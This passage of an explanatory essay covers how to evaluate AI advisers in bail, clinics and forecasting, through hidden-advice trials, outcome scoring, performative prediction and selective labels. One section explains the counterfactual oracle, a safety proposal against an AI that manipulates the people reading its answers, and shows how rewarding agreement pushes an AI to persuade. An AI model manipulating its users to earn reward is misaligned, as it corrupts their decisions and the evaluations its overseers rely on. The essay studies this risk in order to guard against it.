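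In both places, agreement rose most on the recommendations that judges usually rejected, which were for cash bail in Wisconsin and release in Utah. This fits the formula for assisted agreement, in which people can switch only where they would otherwise have disagreed.

Seeing the assessment brought the Wisconsin judge's decisions closer to its recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it left the judge's error rate essentially unchanged. They also found that following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge's own decisions in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. An evaluator who used the 76% as the assessment's score would have credited it for influencing a judge who was better at the task.

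Measuring those errors is harder than counting matches, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation still allows the groups to be compared, because each should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, fewer in that group must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

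The comparison is valid only if the assessment affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant that the assessment predicted he would miss court, and he turned up to prove it wrong, the comparison would be inaccurate.

### The Nairobi clinics

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, July 2026) is an NPR report on a trial at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks clinicians' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

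In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool on one patient could apply what they learned to the next.

Within two weeks, treatment had failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no benefit. However, an expert panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the tool group's notes as better.

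The trial can't show how much seeing the advice changed clinicians' agreement with it, because the tool was switched off in the comparison group rather than running unseen. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. Without hidden alerts for comparison, we can't tell how often clinicians would have done the same thing without seeing the advice.

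*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier rollout at Penda that does have that comparison. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave an almost identical tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging the alerts it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

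| Share of visits | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First check red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| First check red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |
| Last check red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Last check red, at the end | 20% | 40% |

The hidden alerts showed that clinicians were barely responding to the tool at first. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts ended only slightly fewer visits with a red alert than those who couldn't. Without the comparison group, Penda might have concluded that the tool was working well because at least 60% of visits ended without a red alert.

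Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. By the end, 80% of visits finished without a red alert where clinicians could see the alerts, compared with 60% where they couldn't. If a visit without a final red alert counts as agreement, the exposure effect was about 20 percentage points.

That figure includes the effect of the coaching and the rankings as well as the alerts. It may also include changes in what clinicians wrote rather than in how they treated patients. The AI decided from the notes whether a problem had gone away, so a clinician could clear some alerts just by typing a sentence.

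A panel of 108 physicians provided better evidence that care improved, because their ratings didn't depend on the AI's assessments. They rated a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that could see the alerts. However, OpenAI funded the study and selected the physicians, who also saw only the notes.

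### When hidden cases aren't really unaided

First-check alerts fell from 45% to 35%, which shows that advice can shape decisions clinicians make before they see it. Clinicians had learned what triggered a red alert and were avoiding it from the start. If Penda had then begun hiding alerts on some of their visits, their decisions on those visits would have matched the AI more often than the decisions of clinicians who had never used it.

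A hospital can still use the comparison to measure how today's alerts change today's decisions. But agreement on cases where the advice was hidden will overstate how often independent clinicians would agree with the AI. The hospital can get a better estimate by withholding advice from the first day, or by keeping a group of clinicians who have never seen it.

Leakage between colleagues has a similar effect. The Nairobi clinicians shared clinics and could discuss cases, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Suppose that, in the example with 10,000 cases, doctors learned the advice on a tenth of the hidden cases and responded to it as usual. Agreement on the hidden cases would be 71.8% instead of 70%, and the exposure effect would appear to be about 16 points instead of 18. A doctor who pastes the case into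 another chatbot when the official tool is off could cause the same kind of error.

Loss of skill can push the estimate the other way. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode clinicians' abilities, and cite an observational study of endoscopists that raised the same concern. If the AI is usually right and doctors have become worse at working alone, they will agree with it less often on the hidden cases. The exposure effect will then look larger than it was at launch, even though the advice hasn't become more persuasive. Comparing the hidden cases with a silent trial from before launch could reveal the decline, provided the software and the mix of patients haven't changed much.

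### The ethics of hiding a useful warning

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh like a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it without the alert. If Penda had been withholding alerts at random, she might not have seen this one.

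The case for withholding advice is strongest when nobody knows whether it helps. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists in several experiments, so showing advice to everyone is risky too. In the 10,000-case example, hiding the advice on 500 cases changes about 90 decisions. If the AI would have been right in 72 of those and wrong in 18, patients lose on balance. If the numbers are reversed, patients gain, and the hospital learns that the advice was causing more errors than it prevented.

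That uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a hospital should decide in advance how precise an answer it needs and stop withholding the advice once it has one. It can also always show warnings about the most serious dangers, although the estimate then won't apply to those warnings.

A hospital can often measure unaided agreement without depriving anyone of the advice. On a random share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, the software can hide its recommendation until the doctor has entered her decision, then reveal it before anything happens to the patient. This is an independent first reading on a sample of cases instead of all of them. Utah could do this in the first phase of its prescription pilot, when a physician already reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The physician would decide on a few requests from the patient's answers and records alone, then see what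 the AI had recommended. The state would learn how often physicians agree with the AI when they haven't seen its advice, and no patient would lose a safeguard.

Revealing the advice late doesn't work when a decision takes effect immediately, as it can during surgery. In such cases, a second clinician could review the hidden advice soon afterwards and contact the team if it contained something important.

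### When existing records can replace an experiment

Some hospitals already have cases in which doctors didn't see the advice, because the software was down or a department hadn't installed it yet. Off-policy estimation uses records made under one rule for showing advice to estimate what would have happened under another. The simplest method, inverse probability weighting, counts each hidden case more heavily if cases like it were seldom hidden:

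unaided agreement = (sum over hidden cases that match the AI of 1 / probability of being hidden) / all cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones. The software is often down at night, when more of the hard cases arrive, so doctors decide without its advice on 10% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Hidden cases | Matches | Weight | Weighted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
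| Easy | 100 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| All | 600 | 340 | | 1,400 |

The raw agreement rate on the hidden cases is 340 out of 600, or 57%. The weighted rate is 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%. If doctors who see the advice match it on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, comparing the raw rates gives an exposure effect of 29 points, but the real effect is 12.5 points. Most of the raw gap arises because the hidden cases were harder.

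The correction works only if the records contain everything that affected both whether the advice appeared and how the doctor decided. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. If night shifts also have less experienced doctors, and the hospital doesn't account for that, the weighted answer will still be wrong.

Imai and colleagues were unusually well placed to meet a version of this assumption. They wanted to estimate what would have happened if judges had made different bail decisions, which were not randomly assigned. The Utah judges worked from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same material, including the police officers' written accounts of each arrest. By contrast, a doctor at a bedside also notices that a patient looks grey or seems confused, and may never write it down.

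The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of appearing both with and without the advice. Most records from AI software lack this overlap. If the software shows its advice on every case, there are no cases without it to reweight. Utah's prescription reviewers, like its judges, work largely from a file, so the state might be able to record most of what they know. But if they always see the AI's recommendation, the records still can't show how they would decide without it.

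A third requirement is that the advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on another. This can easily fail, as when clinicians at Penda learned to avoid red alerts.

Thresholds and staggered launches can provide more believable comparisons than ordinary records. One example is the confidence threshold for the red triangle in the study of veterinary radiologists. A hospital group that installs software one site at a time can also compare, in the same month, sites that have it with sites that don't yet, as long as it didn't base the order on how well each site was doing.

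Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, recommend wider use of off-policy methods before expensive trials, but warn that the methods' assumptions may not hold in practice. A hospital can test its conclusion by estimating how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the results to change it. If a small difference in staffing could explain the whole exposure effect, the hospital needs to run the experiment, and hiding the advice on 500 cases usually takes less work than arguing about the records.

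### Rewarding an AI only when its answer is hidden

Withholding advice can also change what an AI learns to do. In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke considered how an oracle might use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. One of their proposals, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

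The AI first produces an answer. A random event, which it can't predict or influence, then determines whether the system shows the answer or hides it. If the answer is hidden, the system waits for the result and rewards the AI according to how close it was. If people see the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens:

expected reward = probability of hiding × expected score when hidden

A hidden answer can't change what people do, so the AI can raise its expected reward only by predicting better. It also has to give its best answer every time, because it can't distinguish the answers people will see from the hidden ones. If it could, it would have no incentive to make the visible ones accurate.

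Suppose an AI advises a doctor on a type of prescription renewal request that she would refuse 70% of the time on her own, and the AI can argue very persuasively for renewal.

| AI's answer | Doctor matches it if hidden | Doctor matches it if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 30% | 90% |
| Refuse | 70% | 80% |

The AI does best by recommending renewal if the developer rewards agreement with visible advice. If the developer rewards agreement only when the advice is hidden, the AI does best by recommending refusal, because its persuasive argument can't influence people who don't see it.

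This removes the reward for influencing the doctor, but she still reads most of the answers, and a wrong one can mislead her just as badly. In this example, the AI would also learn to copy her unaided decisions, including her mistakes. If the developer had a better reference standard, they could score the hidden answers against that instead.

The reward must also depend only on the case at hand. If future rewards also count, the AI could use its visible answers to make later hidden cases easier to predict, for example by teaching doctors a simple habit. This is realistic because Penda's clinicians changed their first drafts after weeks of alerts, although nobody designed those alerts to make the clinicians more predictable. Several AIs working in the same clinic could create a similar problem, since one system's visible answer might affect the result that determines another's reward.

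Learning this way is also slow. If the system hides one answer in 20, the developer gets one graded answer for every 20 cases, and each hidden answer leaves somebody without advice.

The design also tests something narrower than people may want to know, because its forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. For example, an AI might predict that, without its warning, a patient will be back in hospital within a month. A doctor can use that forecast to decide whom to help, but if she acts on it and the patient stays well, the forecast will look wrong.

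## Does scoring against later outcomes solve the problem?

Blinding and random withholding give an evaluator human decisions that the AI didn't influence, but those decisions can still be wrong. When the AI makes a prediction, the evaluator can instead score it against what happens. Forecasting is the clearest case, because a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates by 31 March?" has an answer on 1 April whether or not anyone agreed with the AI.

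### Scoring a forecast

For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that a regulator will approve a drug by June. An analyst would have said 60% on her own, but she sees the AI's forecast first and agrees with it, answering 90%. The regulator doesn't approve the drug by then, so both forecasts have a squared error of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her own forecast would have had a squared error of 0.36.

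One miss doesn't show that the AI is a poor forecaster, since one in ten of its 90% forecasts ought to fail. Suppose the analyst copies it on ten such questions, so that their agreement rate is 100% whatever happens. If nine of the events happen, she and the AI both get an average score of 0.09. If only six happen, they both average 0.33, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

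Brier scores, where lower is better, are comparable only on the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 events as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, and so looks better. A vendor with no forecasting skill could also get an impressive score by choosing only rare events, because answering 5% every time would score about 0.05.

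A top ranking can also come from gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that could go either way. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do either very well or very badly. If several forecasters gamble like this, one of them will probably finish ahead of a rival who gave honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

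### Making sure the AI doesn't already know the answer

The safest test is to ask an AI about events that haven't happened yet, store each forecast with the time it was made, and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, so developers often run backtests, in which they ask an AI about past events as if it were an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues found several ways that answers leak into backtests.

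One leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for similar reasons.

Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers looked up "jan 6" and limited the search to pages from before 2020, they got prominent results about US politics, although that date meant little in politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One of the pages had the wrong date.

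A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have inferred the date from earlier reports of the planned meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit, because most developers don't change a version after releasing it.

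Benchmarks in 2026 use both live questions and backtests. ForecastBench, a widely used live benchmark, combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data series such as economic statistics. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a faster one, Polymarket-Sim. Each day it takes 30 questions due to resolve the next day on Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. Developers get results almost immediately, but forecasting events a day ahead is a different skill from forecasting them a year ahead.

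*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) presents a backtest of 287 questions in nine subject areas. The AI can search an archive and the live web, both restricted to material published before the forecast date. A backtest like this also gives immediate results, as long as the date restriction works.

The number of questions can also be misleading. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), ForecastBench can repeat a question in several releases and ask about the same quantity on several dates, so a thousand scores may rest on far fewer than a thousand independent events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench also includes questions about chess players' ratings. Predicting those ratings well is weak evidence that an AI can predict which patients will return to hospital.

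To judge the AI as an adviser, an evaluator needs the analyst's forecast before she saw the advice, the AI's forecast and the analyst's final forecast. In the drug approval example, these score 0.36, 0.81 and 0.81. From the final score alone, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the AI had misled the analyst or whether she would have been just as wrong on her own.

### When forecasters can see the market price

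A market price is also a visible forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 75 cents, the price implies about a 75% chance of the event.

If the event happens, a strong forecaster who said 80% working alone would get a Brier score of 0.04, and a weak one who said 40% would get 0.36. If both first see a market price of 75% and move four-fifths of the way towards it, they answer 76% and 68% and score about 0.06 and 0.10. The gap between them shrinks from 0.32 to less than 0.05, even though the weak forecaster has learned only the price.

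An AI can also copy the market price, which it may find through a search or have seen in training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a claim to match human forecasters may then be circular. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that leading models from 2024 scored about 0.122 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored about 0.121. Someone who saw only the 0.122 might have concluded that the models could forecast as well as the public without seeing the crowd's forecast.

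Paleka and colleagues propose scoring a forecaster's edge over the crowd, which can be done by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. In the example, the market scores 0.0625, so the strong forecaster's unaided 80% has an edge of about 0.02. Anyone who copies the price has an edge of zero, so evaluators can let the AI see it. But they must record the price at the moment of the forecast. If the AI answers a day after the price was recorded, and important news came out in between, it will get credit for reading the news.

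The market may stop being independent of the AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's opinions less diverse and its combined forecast less accurate. It also notes that an AI adviser is a single source that many people consult privately. If enough traders ask the same AI, its mistakes will move the price, and the AI will appear to agree with the market.

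### Experiments with forecasting assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helps people forecast. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group had GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another had the same model, deliberately made worse by instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

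The sabotaged assistant was less accurate than the good one on all six questions. When asked directly about the migrants, it gave a figure 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

The answers were quantities, not probabilities, so the researchers measured the size of each person's error and put the questions on a common scale:

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
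|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the poor one by 28%, which was not a significant difference. Much of the poor assistant's success came from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants answered far too low, perhaps because they confused it with Bitcoin's price, and the poor assistant's larger numbers brought its users closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. That ranking is more believable, but the researchers left the question out only after seeing the results.

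Even then, people using the poor assistant beat the control group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment can't show why. Perhaps a bad estimate still helped people who had no idea whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions. The experiment also can't show how far either assistant moved people from their own judgement, because nobody worked without a chatbot or recorded a forecast before consulting one.

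An assisted person's accuracy can be a poor guide to the AI's. The good assistant's own forecasts were better than the sabotaged assistant's on every question, yet its users did no better overall than the sabotaged assistant's users.

Advice can also improve individuals' forecasts while making the crowd's worse. When the Bitcoin question was excluded, the average person did better with the poor assistant than with no forecasts, but the researchers' median-based measure of crowd error rose from 0.15 to 0.28. People working separately make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but people using the same assistant may share its mistakes. The evidence is weak, because the poor assistant's group had the most accurate crowd when all six questions were included. However, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study by Fügener and colleagues that also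 found AI advice can improve individual accuracy and harm the crowd's.

In a newer pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) scored people, AI and the combination separately. Teams of three forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had a language model, and each person entered their own forecast.

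| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Judging the models by the assisted forecasts would have badly underrated them. So an outcome score can also be contaminated, if it measures the person and the AI together but the evaluator credits it to the AI.

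The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. This is only weak evidence against asking doctors for their own answer first. Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so checking a guess may not have caused the poor scores. Only nine people worked this way, and teammates could influence one another.

People who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored much worse than even the weakest model did alone (0.071), perhaps because they altered the answers or received different ones in conversation. The comparison with the market is also uncertain, because the pilot didn't set when people made their forecasts relative to the market price. Ming plans to set that timing in a larger replication.

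### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies have collected this kind of evidence for decades. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 sales forecasts from four companies. Software forecast each product's sales, planners could adjust the number, and the records contained both forecasts and the actual sales.

Acceptance rates would have been misleading here because they would have made a retailer's forecasting software look much better than a food manufacturer's. Planners at the manufacturer changed 92% of the software's forecasts, while those at the retailer changed only 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they probably had no time to change most of them.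 The software's average error on the forecasts they left alone was 19.3%, while repeating the previous week's sales would have given an average error of 17.5%.

At the other three companies, the effect of an adjustment depended on its direction:

| Adjustment | Software's average error | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Planner raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Planner lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% |

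Together, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism. The median error for increases still fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of large mistakes must have raised the average. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the study's published version, reports that small adjustments often damaged accuracy, while larger ones tended to improve it.

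An outcome score is fair only if the forecaster was trying to predict that outcome. At the retailer, raising a forecast increased the average error from 32% to 65%, but planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which is more than they expected to sell. If the software predicted sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 to be safe. Similarly, if developers set a medical AI to raise an alarm at a 5% risk, 19 in 20 alarms at that level should turn out to be false.

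*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* summarises recent field studies suggesting that the value of human adjustment depends on the setting. In one large retail experiment, automatic forecasts did best over short periods in uncertain conditions, and human involvement improved accuracy over longer periods in stable ones. In a bakery business, AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

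The bakery result could have occurred because the forecast limited what the shop could sell. Suppose customers want 100 loaves, but the AI predicts sales of 80. The bakery bakes 80, sells out and records sales of 80, so the forecast looks perfect.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. The influence can make a prediction wrong, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads.

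In medicine, a gloomy prediction can lead to less treatment and so to the predicted death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the treatment's side effects. It decides to treat those likely to live longest and builds a model to identify them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis and they don't get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

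Here is the same case with invented numbers. Radiotherapy has no effect on patients with slow-growing tumours and doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing ones. The model learned from the period when everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
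| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's scores improve. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises because the two groups now differ more. Its Brier score improves because deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours have become more predictable. If the doctors always followed the model, their agreement with it was 100% as well.

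Conversely, a model's measured accuracy can fall when doctors treat the patients it rates as highest risk. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and the hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' rates closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that chose models by their accuracy would drop this one despite its benefit to patients and keep the earlier model that led to deaths.

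A hospital can't tell from calibration alone whether a model is helping or harming patients. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example only 20% do, so the model fails the check. The heart attack model fails too, because it predicted a 30% risk for a group whose risk is now 15%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that stays calibrated before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where that made no difference to the outcome.

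The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone alike and that the model divides patients into just two groups. Real decisions are more complicated, but in the paper's simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC without any unusually large treatment effects. The paper also points out that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

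Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent doctors from discovering their mistakes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of these patients receives the treatment.

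This can happen even if the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. Once doctors stop treatment, nobody can find out whether the patient would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that an AI which learns from such records could reinforce its own judgements. The article suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which requires the hospital to have recorded who saw which prediction.

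Warning systems have the reverse problem because they are meant to prompt action that prevents the outcomes they predict. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), their predictions can be treated as estimates of the risk if nobody were using the system, which is also what a counterfactual oracle predicts. If a developer retrains the system on patients whom its warnings saved, the system may learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

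Making the AI account for its own influence doesn't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the radiotherapy example, a model that predicted 20% survival for fast-growing tumours would be perfectly calibrated as long as the hospital kept refusing to treat those tumours.

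### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Some outcomes are visible only after a particular decision. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the rest, and 140 of those released miss court. If the judge had released all 1,000, the share missing court could have been anywhere from 14%, if none of the 300 in jail would have missed it, to 44%, if all of them would have. The records alone can't narrow this range, so they also can't show whether an AI was right to rate most of those 300 as high-risk.

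Joshi and colleagues describe a medical version of this problem. AI can look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. Developers can score the AI only on patients who had both tests.

Suppose 10,000 patients have an ECG and doctors send 1,000 of them for an echocardiogram. The AI flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The disease is much more common among the patients whose doctors were already worried:

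| | Had an echocardiogram | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 270 |
| Flagged patients | 310 | 1,089 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 240 (77%) | 216 (20%) |

The hospital would see that 77% of the AI's warnings were right. If it then used the AI to screen everyone else, four in five warnings would be false.

Reweighting can help here too, but only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctor's choice. When they don't, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers, like the range for missed court dates. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. They propose filling some of the gaps using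 cases that experts decide consistently. This means scoring the AI partly against human judgement again, which isn't a fair test if the experts were consistent because they all followed the AI's advice.

The problem gets worse once people act on the AI's advice, because that advice then affects which cases the AI is scored on. If it recommends against a scan and the doctor agrees, any disease it missed stays out of the data, at least until the patient returns with worse symptoms. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant and every accepted applicant turns out well. The data can't show whether the rejected applicants would also have done well. Doctors overrule a more persuasive AI less often, so the hospital collects less evidence about its mistakes.

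### What randomisation can repair

To find out whether a self-fulfilling prediction is harming people, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can see the model's predictions, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, 100 of every 200 patients would survive six months if clinicians couldn't see the prediction, and 80 if they could. Comparing survival before and after the model's launch is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime.

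The hospital can also use the hidden group to score the predictions themselves, since the predictions couldn't affect those patients. But a doctor's own pessimism could still affect what happened to them. If doctors already tended to give up on a certain kind of patient, the AI would get credit for predicting the deaths that followed.

Randomly hiding the advice lets researchers compare error rates with and without it, as in the Wisconsin bail experiment. It doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because a judge who can't see a risk score still sends people to jail. Filling in the missing outcomes would require randomising the decision itself. A court can't jail people at random, but a hospital can offer a harmless test to a random sample of patients. If it scanned a random 200 of the 1,089 flagged patients who hadn't had an echocardiogram, it would expect to find the disease in about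 40, and could estimate the share of warnings that were correct to within about 6 percentage points.

Finding the patients the AI missed is harder. Only 54 of the 7,911 patients with neither a scan nor a flag have the disease, so scanning 200 of them at random would probably find one or two.

Randomisation also can't make an outcome arrive sooner. Some ForecastBench questions resolve after ten years, by which time the model that answered them will be long out of use. Serious harm from a wrong prescription renewal may be late and rare. If it normally follows one renewal in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI had doubled the rate. Utah's pilot received only 2,317 requests in nine months.

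Other questions never get an agreed answer. Even Polymarket, where people have money at stake, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways, according to Paleka and colleagues. In the study of knee X-rays, the expert panel found many images too ambiguous to label. Randomly assigning who sees the AI's advice would show how it changes people's answers on those images, but not whether the new answers are better. For such cases, the best available standard is still the judgement of several people who haven't seen the AI's answer, reported with how often they disagree.
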